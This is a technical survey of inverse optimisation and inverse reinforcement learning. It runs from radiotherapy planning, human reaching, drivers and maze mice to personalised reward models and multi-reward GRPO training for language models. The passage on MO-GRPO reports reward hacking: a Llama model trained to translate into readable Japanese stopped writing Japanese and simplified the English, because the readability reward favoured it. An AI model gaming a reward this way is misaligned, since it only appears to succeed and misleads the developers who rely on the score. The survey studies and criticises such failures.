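A radiotherapy plan has to give a tumour a high dose while sparing the organs around it. A computer finds the plan by optimising a weighted combination of objectives, possibly dozens. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes the usual routine, in which a planner picks the weights by hand, computes a plan, evaluates it and tries again if necessary. The alternative is to infer weights from past treatments and use them for new patients.

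A past treatment plan may not be optimal for any weights. For such cases, Chan, Craig and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy*, find weights that make the plan nearly weakly efficient. A plan is weakly efficient if no other plan is better on every objective.

A robot may reproduce a plan badly even when it uses the weights that make the plan closest to optimal. The imperfect demonstrator from earlier achieves 0.6 of the maximum deliveries and 0.5 of the maximum help. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best weighted return is smallest, at 0.13, when the weight on deliveries is 0.7. But policies A and B tie at that weight, so a robot that uses it might follow A and help nobody.

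*Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) infers weights from past prostate cancer treatments in several ways, computes a new plan from each set of weights, and checks how well the new plan preserves the clinical measurements of the original. This is a sensible test for a hospital, which needs good plans, but it gives weaker evidence about what the planners value. A planner who adjusts weights by trial and error may stop because the plan is good enough or because time has run out, but the method treats the stopping point as the intended trade-off.

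*Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment* (Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer, 2022) also infers which objectives to include. Based on curves showing how much of each organ receives each dose, it reports that the learned objectives closely represent clinicians' hidden preferences. But if two organs tend to receive similar doses, an objective for one can replace an objective for the other, and the curves will still look right except in patients with unusual anatomy.

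### Reaching for a bar

People can move an arm to a target in many ways, yet they tend to move in similar ways. Researchers have explained this by supposing that the brain minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. They have proposed many costs, several of which predict much the same path to a fixed point.

In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) chose a task in which different costs predict different movements. Twenty people looked at a tall vertical bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it at any height they liked. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures, 2,000 movements in all. The eight candidate costs included mechanical energy, the effort of the nerves that drive the muscles, and several measures of how jerkily the hand or joints move.

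To infer one person's weights, the method guesses a set of weights, computes the best movement from each posture, measures how far those movements are from the person's average movements, and adjusts the guess. This took about 10,000 optimisations for the whole group. The predicted paths were off by 3.6 cm on average. For 15 of the 20 people, the inferred cost was essentially a mixture of energy and joint acceleration.

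The weights themselves are hard to interpret. For the most typical person, the second-largest weight belonged to a cost that favours short paths, in a special sense that takes the arm's inertia into account. Yet this cost made up less than 1 per cent of the total, because its numbers were small. Berret and colleagues therefore also report each cost's share of the total,

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i C_i}{\sum_j w_j C_j},$$

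where $C_i$ is the size of cost *i* for the movement. Across the group, energy made up about 40 per cent and joint smoothness about 35 per cent.

Unlike weights, shares don't depend on units. The typical ratio of the weight on energy to the weight on joint acceleration was about 10 to 1. If the angles were in radians, switching to degrees would multiply squared acceleration by about 3,300 and change the ratio to about 33,000 to 1, with no change in the movement. But shares can also mislead, because every way of touching the bar takes at least some energy, and that minimum raises energy's share without affecting which movement is best.

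Similar costs can also exchange weight. If one cost is always about *c* times another, then

$$w_1 C_1 + w_2 C_2 \approx (w_1 + c\,w_2)\,C_1,$$

and the data determine only the sum in brackets. Joint acceleration and joint jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) are close to this case, so Berret and colleagues conclude only that people care about "joint smoothness" in general.

Their evidence for a mixture comes from comparing one fixed mixture, used for everybody, with each cost alone. Only the mixture predicted the curvature of the paths well. However, its predictions of the height at which people touched the bar were off by about 8 cm, compared with 5 cm for joint smoothness alone and 11 cm for energy alone. They chose the mixture using the same movements on which they tested it. A weighted sum with adjustable weights includes each cost alone as a special case, so it should fit the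 data used to set the weights at least as well as any one cost does.

In a later experiment, a mixture of costs had no statistically significant advantage over a single cost. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* reports an average error of 5.5 cm for a combination of three costs and 6.2 cm for the cost based on the arm's motion alone.

Two of Berret and colleagues' subjects behaved erratically. One touched the bar all over, and the other began to do so halfway through. The inferred weight on energy was zero for both, and their prediction errors were among the largest, at 6.1 and 6.2 cm. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people who are optimising something else. However, a third person, whose behaviour they did not describe as unusual, had an error of 6.5 cm. The method also fits only average movements, so the weights for an erratic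 person describe a path they may rarely have taken.

### Weights that change within a movement

In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's weights change during a movement, using data from two of the same 20 people. They divided each reach into equal segments and used a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer separate weights on seven costs for each segment and starting posture. The table gives the average error in the predicted joint angles, in degrees.

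| Movements predicted | One set of weights | Six segments | Eight segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 used for learning | 10.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 others by the same person | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 20 by another person | 11.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

More weights always make it easier to fit the movements used for learning, and eight segments need 56 weights per posture instead of seven. The other two rows are better evidence because those movements were not used for learning. Letting the weights change between segments still improves the predictions there, although going from six segments to eight makes them slightly worse for the second person. The benefit also depends on the posture. For one of the five postures, a single set of weights was already accurate to about 3 degrees on the same person's other movements, and eight segments barely improved on it.

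The largest weights tended to be on joint acceleration at the start and end of the reach. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that people want to start smoothly and stop precisely. If so, the inferred weights may change because none of the seven costs rewards accuracy. A person who cares equally about accuracy throughout the reach, and slows down near the bar to achieve it, could seem to suddenly care more about acceleration.

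Unlike Berret and colleagues, they found that energy mattered only marginally, and only in three postures. They suggest the difference comes from normalisation, because the earlier method fixed one weight at 1 and theirs did not. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fixing a positive weight at 1 rescales all the weights together, which leaves the best movement unchanged, although it might affect which weights a search finds. The two studies also used different lists of costs and different measures of error, and the newer one covers only two people.

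### Drivers and a dam

An extension of Pirotta and Restelli's gradient method sorts people into groups with similar weights. In one application, ten people drove a simulated car on a three-lane motorway for a total of 5.5 hours. Three penalties served as the objectives: staying out of the right-hand lane when it was free, changing lanes, and driving close behind another vehicle. The method found these groups:

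| Number of drivers | Right lane free but unused | Changing lanes | Close to the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Nine of the ten drivers have no weight on lane changes, but they may still avoid needless ones. A needless lane change can already lower their score on the other two objectives, so the data give little reason to penalise it again. The weights also depend on the sizes of the penalties. The penalty is 30 points for each lane change and one point for each tenth of a second spent ignoring a free right lane. If the lane-change penalty were 3 points instead, the last driver's weights of 0.19 and 0.81 would become about 0.02 and 0.98.

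Training a new agent on each group's weights partly tests those weights. For three groups, the agent did at least roughly as well as the drivers by the inferred reward, as it should. For the group of five, it did worse than the drivers, which is evidence of a problem with the training more than with the weights. Policies that imitated one driver often failed to predict others in the same group. Drivers with the same aims may drive differently, or the groups may combine people with different aims.

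The same approach can divide a long record into periods with different weights. At Lake Como in northern Italy, a dam operator has to hold back enough water for farms downstream without flooding the city of Como. The weights inferred from daily records from 1946 to 2010 are 0.47 for avoiding floods, 0.34 for meeting the demand for water and 0.19 for avoiding drought. When the record is divided into five periods, the weights change greatly between them. From 1960 to 1988, meeting demand has the largest weight, at 0.47. From 1989 to 2002, after a record flood in 1987, avoiding floods has a weight of 0.94. From 2003 to 2010, which included several severe droughts, the weights are 0.59 for avoiding drought, 0.41 for meeting demand and almost zero for avoiding floods.

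The explanation is plausible, since a disaster may well change an operator's priorities. But it is weaker evidence than a prediction, because the fit keeps improving as periods are added, and five were chosen partly because they were easy to explain historically. The weight of 0.94 should also be treated cautiously, because extreme weights are often a sign of badly chosen objectives. The method can make the gradients cancel by putting nearly all the weight on an objective that the operator's policy hardly affects.

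### Mice in a maze

Several research groups have analysed the same recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. Ten thirsty mice could drink at a water port in the maze, and another ten mice were not thirsty and had no port. All the mice could move freely between the maze and their home for seven hours.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, infer both the reward functions and the weights. Their model gives location *s* at time *t* the reward

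$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s),$$

where each "goal map" $u_k$ assigns a fixed reward to every location and its weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ drifts smoothly over time. The method alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights.

From 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice, the method recovered one map that rewards the water port and another that rewards home. The weight on water started high and then fell, and home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map that rewards many places in the maze. On trips held out of the fitting, the model predicted the mice's choices much better than two methods with fixed rewards. The comparison somewhat favoured the model, because Ashwood and colleagues also used held-out trips to choose settings such as the number of maps.

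As with other learned rewards, the data can't separate the scale of a map from its weight. If all the weights rise together, it's also hard to tell whether the mouse wants everything more or is just choosing less randomly.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling weight on water to satiation and fatigue. But the port supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse whose thirst never changed would have a good reason to leave after drinking. This explanation seems at least as likely. The model doesn't record when the mouse last drank, so it can only represent the effect of an empty port as a loss of interest in water. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let rewards and policies depend on the recent past, and their model describes animal behaviour better than models without this memory.

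It is also unclear whether the weights change gradually or abruptly. Ashwood and colleagues fit one sequence of weights to all the trips in a group. If every mouse lost interest in water abruptly, but some after four seconds and others after eight, the shared weight would still fall gradually. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead assumes that a mouse has one goal at a time and switches between goals. It describes the thirsty mice as moving between "thirsty" and "tired" states, and the other mice as moving between "exploring" and "tired".

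In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (May 2026), Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker also assume separate goals, but they use a small neural network with a memory to estimate which goal is active at each step. With three goals, which they name water, home and explore, their model gave the thirsty mice's actual choices a typical probability of about 52 per cent on held-out data, compared with 48 per cent for Ke and colleagues' model. They did not compare it with Ashwood and colleagues' model, so the results don't show whether goals switch or drift.

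The advantage may also be partly artificial. As Sheng and colleagues describe it, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. If they calculated the test score with the same input, the network could choose a goal to suit an action already in its input.

Predictions keep improving as goals are added, so they don't determine the number of goals either. The typical probability rises from 42 per cent with one goal to 52 per cent with three and 59 per cent with six. Sheng and colleagues stop at three because the maze has only two obvious destinations and a third goal can represent exploration. They also analysed recordings of people controlling a robot arm, where four goals matched recognisable phases such as grasping and carrying an object. More goals again improved the predictions but divided the movements into pieces too short to interpret.

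### From predictions to values

Weights that predict held-out behaviour well are a good summary of what someone does in similar situations. They can be useful even if they describe habits or limitations instead of values. A driver may keep right because an instructor once advised it, and a radiotherapy planner may accept a high dose to one organ because the software offers nothing better. If the road or the software changes, explaining these choices by habit or limitation leads to different predictions than explaining them by values.

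An experimenter can also change what a person or animal wants and see whether the inferred weights change accordingly. The maze recordings come close to this test, since the water map appears only for the thirsty mice. But the other mice had no water port, so their behaviour could not have revealed an interest in water. A third group that had a port but was not thirsty would show how much of the difference comes from thirst.

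With animals, researchers can compare inferred rewards with brain signals. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from 159 sequences of behaviour, such as sniffing and grooming, by mice that explored an arena without explicit reward. The average inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine fluctuations in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain. The comparison is useful because the method did not use the dopamine recordings. However, a correlation of 0.3 means that one quantity accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the other, and dopamine is itself an imperfect measure of what a mouse finds rewarding.

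## Reward functions and personal weights learned from ratings of language models

Many people rate the responses of language models, but each person supplies few ratings. The PRISM dataset, released in 2024, contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, with a median of 19 comparisons per person (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). That is too few to learn a separate reward function for each person, which took more than 500 comparisons in a test by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*). Several methods therefore learn a small set of basis reward functions from everyone's ratings, so that each person's ratings only have to determine that person's weights.

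### A shared basis

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, published in April, start from a reward model that has already learned general preferences. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, this model computes a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, before it produces a score. Bose and colleagues leave the embedding *e*(*x*, *y*) as it is and learn a matrix *A* that turns it into a few basis rewards. Each person *i* then has weights over these:

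$$\mathbf R(x,y) = A\,e(x,y), \qquad r_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y).$$

To keep the weights on the simplex during training, the method stores an unrestricted number $z_{ik}$ for each weight and converts these numbers with the softmax function, $w_{ik} = \exp(z_{ik})/\sum_j \exp(z_{ij})$.

Suppose the basis rewards measure detail and warmth, and one response scores 2 higher than another on detail but 1 lower on warmth. A person with weights (0.8, 0.2) has a reward difference of 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry model gives an 80 per cent chance that they prefer the first response. For a person with weights (0.2, 0.8), the chance is 40 per cent.

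Training adjusts the matrix and everybody's weights together to make the observed answers as probable as possible. If $D_i$ is the set of person *i*'s comparisons, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses, the method minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D_i} \log\Big(1+\exp\big(r_i(x,y^-)-r_i(x,y^+)\big)\Big).$$

Dividing by the number of comparisons gives each person equal influence on the basis functions. With five basis functions and 643 people, the method learns about 24,000 numbers, while a separate linear reward function for each person would need 2.6 million.

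For a new person, the method keeps the matrix fixed and minimises the same loss over the weights alone. With five basis functions there are only four free numbers to find, but weights fitted to a few answers can still be wrong. In the example, after a single answer in favour of the more detailed response, the best fit puts all the weight on detail. Single comparisons seem to have led to extreme weights in Hwang and colleagues' experiment too.

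*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) makes a similar proposal, with many parameters that everybody shares and a few for each person.

### Better questions and uncertain weights

Shenfeld and colleagues published their own version a month before LoRe. Their weights can be negative, and a penalty on their squared size keeps them from growing too large. Fitting the basis and the weights together can lead to a poor solution, so they first arrange the answers in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They then extract the few patterns that best reproduce the table and use them as the starting point for the basis and the weights. This method requires many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate their answers.

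Their method also chooses what to ask a new person. Let $\phi_s$ be the difference in basis rewards between the two responses in question *s*, and let $p_s$ be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first. The information gathered so far is

$$H = \beta I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^{\top},$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty. The next question should have a large value of $\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$, which means that it tests a combination of rewards about which the earlier answers say little. If every question so far has been about length, for instance, the next pair might differ in formality. A language model then writes two responses with roughly the required difference. With simulated people, 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

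Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT. After 15 questions, the volunteers preferred responses tailored to them over GPT-4o's ordinary responses 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). This is encouraging, especially since the basis came from simulated people. But the volunteers never saw responses tailored to someone else. If most of them liked confident, engaging answers, those responses might also have been preferred to GPT-4o's ordinary ones.

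*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, April 2026) addresses the problem of overconfident weights. It represents a person as a bell-shaped distribution over positions in a space of preferences. Each answer contributes its own distribution. The method multiplies these together, so more precise answers have more influence and the result narrows as answers accumulate. Each basis function also has a distribution in this space. A softmax turns the distances between the person's distribution and those of the basis functions into positive weights that sum to one.

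For each comparison, the method computes the mean μ and variance *v* of the basis functions' reward differences, using the person's weights. With σ standing for the logistic function, it predicts the first response with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

With equal weights on detail and warmth, the earlier pair of responses has a mean difference of 0.5 and a variance of 2.25, which lowers the prediction from 62 to 59 per cent. The variance measures how much the basis functions disagree, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about the person. Somebody known to care equally about detail and warmth gets the same cautious prediction as somebody whose weights are equal because evidence is lacking.

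The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out comparisons. The published figures come from Bose and colleagues, and the later ones from Lee and colleagues, who reran LoRe with a different underlying model, so only differences within each set are meaningful. The simulated people are a very diverse group. The summaries come from a dataset in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 150 training comparisons per worker.

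| Data | Published: one shared reward | Published: LoRe | Later: one shared reward | Later: LoRe | Later: variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Summaries | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

In the rerun, LoRe's advantage on PRISM disappears. The variational method keeps a lead of 1.7 points over one shared reward, and its predicted probabilities are also closer to the observed frequencies. For new PRISM participants, however, its lead over the best rival method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from each person. One comparison gives very little information about a person, so some of the gain probably comes from better training rather than better knowledge of individuals. A shared reward function built on a larger model also does well. *PEBS* (2026) reports that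 one reached 64.0 per cent accuracy on PRISM participants held out of training, although the data were split differently.

Lee and colleagues also reran Shenfeld and colleagues' method. In the very diverse simulated group, it predicted 94.4 per cent of answers for people in the training data but only 81.1 per cent for new people, compared with 90.5 per cent for the shared reward. A likely reason is that its penalty pulls a new person's weights towards zero, which means no preferences. Pulling them towards weights that reflect what most people like would make more sense.

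### LoRe's published accuracies

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in LoRe's released code that helps explain the discrepancy. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the reward model with extra brackets and quotation marks, and a learner could pick the right response by its punctuation. Fixing this lowered LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 98 to about 59 per cent, which is no better than the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues say the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published accuracies.

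It is unclear how much the bug inflated each figure. The published accuracy on PRISM is 71 per cent, not 98, and the same punctuation should also have raised the accuracy of the shared reward function, which was only 62.5 per cent. The original result was surprising in any case, because LoRe predicted new participants exactly as well as those in its training data, despite having fewer than four comparisons from each new participant on average.

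### Separating the population from the person

Eldagla and colleagues' own method, published in November 2026, splits each person's weights into a population part and a personal part:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{\mathbf w} + \boldsymbol\delta_u).$$

The columns of *V* are the basis reward functions, $\bar{\mathbf w}$ is the same for everybody, and $\boldsymbol\delta_u$ is specific to person *u*. Training maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with separate penalties on the size of the population's reward and of the personal departures from it. The reward function of a person with few answers therefore stays close to the population's. Setting every $\boldsymbol\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward function for everybody, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

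The weights can be negative, so one person can reward what another penalises. If the weights were restricted to the simplex, a model with a single basis function would give everybody a weight of one, and so the same reward function. If that function measured length, the model could not represent both a person who likes long answers and a person who likes short ones. With signed weights, it can give the first person a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1.

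Eldagla and colleagues show this with 60 simulated people, each of whom likes some of ten qualities and dislikes others. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 51 per cent of held-out answers and the signed model predicted 89 per cent. With two basis functions, LoRe also reached 89 per cent, because one function could represent a direction and the other its opposite.

Requiring non-negative weights therefore restricts the model little once there are several basis functions. One extra function is always enough to remove the restriction. For example, a learner can cover every mixture of liking or disliking length *L* and formality *F* with the three functions *L*, *F* and −*L* − *F*. Equal weights on the last two give −*L*/2, a dislike of length. The functions may need larger values, but the learner can choose those freely. Signed weights also have a drawback, because they allow any invertible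 mixing of the basis, as discussed earlier. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only complete reward functions, not the individual columns of *V*.

The simulated test was also fairly simple. One signed basis function can produce only one ranking of the responses and its reverse. If that is enough to predict 89 per cent of the answers, the 60 people must mostly have had one of two opposite preferences. The method was worse at telling individuals apart, and matched only about half of them to the preferences assigned to them.

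### No gain from the personal part

The personal part didn't improve predictions on real data. Eldagla and colleagues used Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected from 3,603 people in five countries. They sampled 200 people who each had at least 50 usable English comparisons, with a median of 225. The full model predicted about 67 per cent of held-out answers, 3 points more than the pretrained reward model, but all of the gain came from the population part. The personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points. On PRISM, a person's own reward function predicted their answers about as well as one fitted to another participant chosen at random.

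With five or more basis functions, LoRe had an accuracy of 61 per cent on Community Alignment, which was worse than the pretrained model. It fitted 99.5 per cent of the training answers, so it was memorising them. Eldagla and colleagues attribute this to weak regularisation. With one basis function, LoRe is an ordinary shared reward function, and it did nearly as well as the pretrained model.

They also froze the basis and the population part, and fitted personal parts for 60 new people. The accuracies are in per cent.

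| Comparisons from each new person | Population part only | With a personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

At every number of comparisons, it was at least as good to ignore the new person's answers and use the population's reward function.

This function depends on the population it is fitted to. The one fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8 per cent of answers on Community Alignment, less than the pretrained model's 63.6. It is also hard to say what the function rewards. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions in the embedding for 11 qualities, such as confidence and fluency, and found weak but detectable similarities to seven. But each direction came from examples written by a language model, and the directions changed when a different model wrote the examples. For repetition, the two models' examples gave partly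 opposed directions.

### Are the individual differences too small to find?

People's answers are noisy, which limits how much any personal reward function can improve predictions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. If somebody gives their usual answer with probability *p*, two independent answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For 68 per cent agreement, *p* is 0.8 if every comparison is equally hard, and lower on average if some are clear and others are nearly random. Leaving ties aside, even a perfect model of each person would therefore predict only 68 to 80 per cent of such answers. The sample is tiny and the task is different, but a shared reward function that predicts 67 per cent of answers may not leave much room for improvement.

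An experiment with PRISM's own participants also suggests that individual differences matter only a little. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of them returned after two years and talked to three language models without knowing which was which: an unmodified model, a version trained on everybody's PRISM answers, and a version that also had personal parameters built from shared components. On a 100-point scale, they rated the version trained on everybody's answers 4.3 points above the unmodified model, and the personal version another 1.5 points higher. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from what the participants had in common. The remaining difference is statistically significant but small, and the experiment did not test the personal model with another participant's parameters.

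When Kirk and colleagues showed the participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This stability is weak evidence of individual differences, because people may hold stable preferences that nearly everybody shares.

Zhang and colleagues argue that people do differ, but that the responses they compare are too alike to show it. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses written to express different values, for example traditional or secular ones, and the choices varied widely within every country. Some of this variation must be noise, because each person saw only about seven prompts on each of two dimensions of values, and even random choices would scatter people's average scores considerably. But their argument that the responses are too alike is convincing. When language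 models produced four responses to a prompt in the usual way, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none emphasising economic and physical security, so people who would prefer such a response could not choose it.

This could explain the result on PRISM, whose responses came from 21 models in the usual way. It explains the result on Community Alignment less well, because Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to write varied responses. Eldagla and colleagues' sample may still have been less diverse than the full dataset, since two-thirds of the dataset's comparisons are not in English.

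Too little data per person could explain the PRISM result, but again this is less likely for Community Alignment, where the personal part gave no gain even among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. Eldagla and colleagues also planted a preference in PRISM's embeddings, with half the people for it and half against. They recovered it from 15 comparisons per person, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. However, the weakest preference they report planting was half as large as the typical difference between two whole responses. If the embeddings varied equally in all 4,096 directions, a typical difference along any one of them would be a sixty-fourth of the total. The test shows that the method can find a very strong disagreement from this much data, but real disagreements may be far weaker.

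The penalty on personal departures is another possible explanation. Tuning selected the strongest penalty that Eldagla and colleagues tried, which keeps people's reward functions close to the population's and almost guarantees a change near zero. When they weakened the penalty and then removed it, the personal part still added nothing. However, training stopped when performance on validation data levelled off, which may have kept the personal parts small even without a penalty.

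The basis may also be unable to express how people differ. It is a linear function of an embedding from a model trained to predict general preferences, and that training does little to preserve details that matter only to some people. Each person's weights are also the same for every prompt. A religious person may want an answer about grief to mention faith but have ordinary tastes in answers about spreadsheets, and one set of weights could easily miss this. The planted preferences don't test either possibility, because Eldagla and colleagues built them from directions in the embedding and applied them to every prompt.

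The most likely explanation seems to be that individual differences exist but are small compared with the noise in people's answers to everyday prompts. Eldagla and colleagues claim only that they found no reliable benefit using their method with these data and this embedding. A better test would have the same people judge the same pairs twice, using responses that differ on questions where people are known to disagree. The repeated answers would show how much of each person's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a personal reward function could explain.

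## Training language models on several rewards

Even a developer who trains one language model for everybody usually needs several rewards, because a response can be correct but too long, or perfectly formatted but wrong. Developers typically write or train a reward for each quality, choose the weights by hand and train on the combination. They therefore know the rewards and weights from the start, but the trained model may still not reflect the weights.

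### Group-relative training

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often between 4 and 16. If response *j* earns $r_{k,j}$ on reward *k*, its total is $R_j = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,j}$, and its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

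Dividing by the standard deviation removes any factor that all the rewards share, so only the ratios between the weights matter. In MORAL, the sum of the weights matters too.

The ratios don't settle how much influence each reward has, because a reward affects the advantages only if the responses score differently on it. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this. In the simplest case, the rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted and the group is large. The correlation between reward *i* and the advantage is then

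$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward *k*. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage hardly depends on the first reward.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A version of Llama trained with GRPO eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it simplified the English sentence instead, and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. On the test set, a language model acting as judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36 per cent of the time. Normalising each reward separately raised this to 69 per cent. This limited the damage but did not fix the underlying fault, which is that the measure of Japanese readability gives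 English very high scores.

### Normalising before adding

The method in that comparison, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published a similar method in January 2026 under the name Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It applies the weights after normalising:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

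GDPO then normalises these sums across all the prompts in the training batch. This keeps the updates about the same size however many rewards there are. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a small example. A model writes two responses to a prompt, and each response can earn 0 or 1 on each of two equally weighted rewards. The table shows the second response's advantage before GDPO's final step. The first response's advantage is the negative of this.

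| Total rewards of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Equal totals | 0 | 0 |

When a prompt has two responses, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or on both. GDPO gives it a larger advantage if it scores higher on both. Both methods rank the two responses the same way, so they differ in how strongly the prompt affects the update compared with other prompts.

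GDPO can't distinguish every combination of rewards. Suppose three responses each have a total of 1, with the first two satisfying one reward and the third satisfying the other. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. But when the weights are equal, the advantages are all zero, because the two rewards are exact opposites and their normalised values cancel. The same happens in any group where two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response.

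A simpler change, which some other methods use, is to subtract the mean without dividing. The advantages in the first and third rows of the table then become 0.5 and 1. Liu and colleagues also tested this and found that it can fail badly.

### Results on tools, mathematics and code

The first experiment with GDPO trained two small Qwen models to call external tools. One reward, either 0 or 1, measured whether the response was correctly formatted. The other, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model had chosen the right tools and filled in the right details. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted responses was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO's accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and its share of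 correctly formatted responses was 0.6 points higher.

Without GRPO's division, the smaller model had an accuracy of 29.3 per cent but never learned the format. A likely reason is that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. When all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, the division scales up even a small difference in their format rewards. Without it, that difference stays small compared with the differences in correctness on other prompts.

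The unequal ranges also make it harder to say why GDPO beat GRPO. Dividing each reward by a fixed quantity, such as its range, would have removed the mismatch too, but the comparison did not test this.

The experiments in mathematics are more informative on this point, because both rewards were either 0 or 1. One rewarded a correct answer and the other a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models and tested each on five sets of problems, giving 15 comparisons. GDPO had the higher accuracy in ten, GRPO in four, and they tied in one. GDPO also produced fewer overlong responses in all 15. Its largest advantage in accuracy was on AIME, a difficult American competition, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4 per cent with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO mostly avoided the drop in accuracy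 that occurred with GRPO.

For code, models were rewarded for the share of tests they passed, for staying within a length limit, and for writing programs that ran without errors. With the first two rewards, models trained with GDPO passed between 1 and 3 percentage points more tests than those trained with GRPO on four benchmarks. With all three, they passed about the same number of tests, but the GDPO models wrote fewer overlong responses and fewer programs with errors. The published tables for mathematics and code don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

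Two other experiments also favour normalising first. In one by Ichihara and colleagues, an agent chose among 50 options and received three rewards with very different amounts of noise. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO. But all three rewards had the same best option on average, so the experiment shows that normalisation can reduce the influence of noise, but it doesn't test whether normalisation balances conflicting objectives better.

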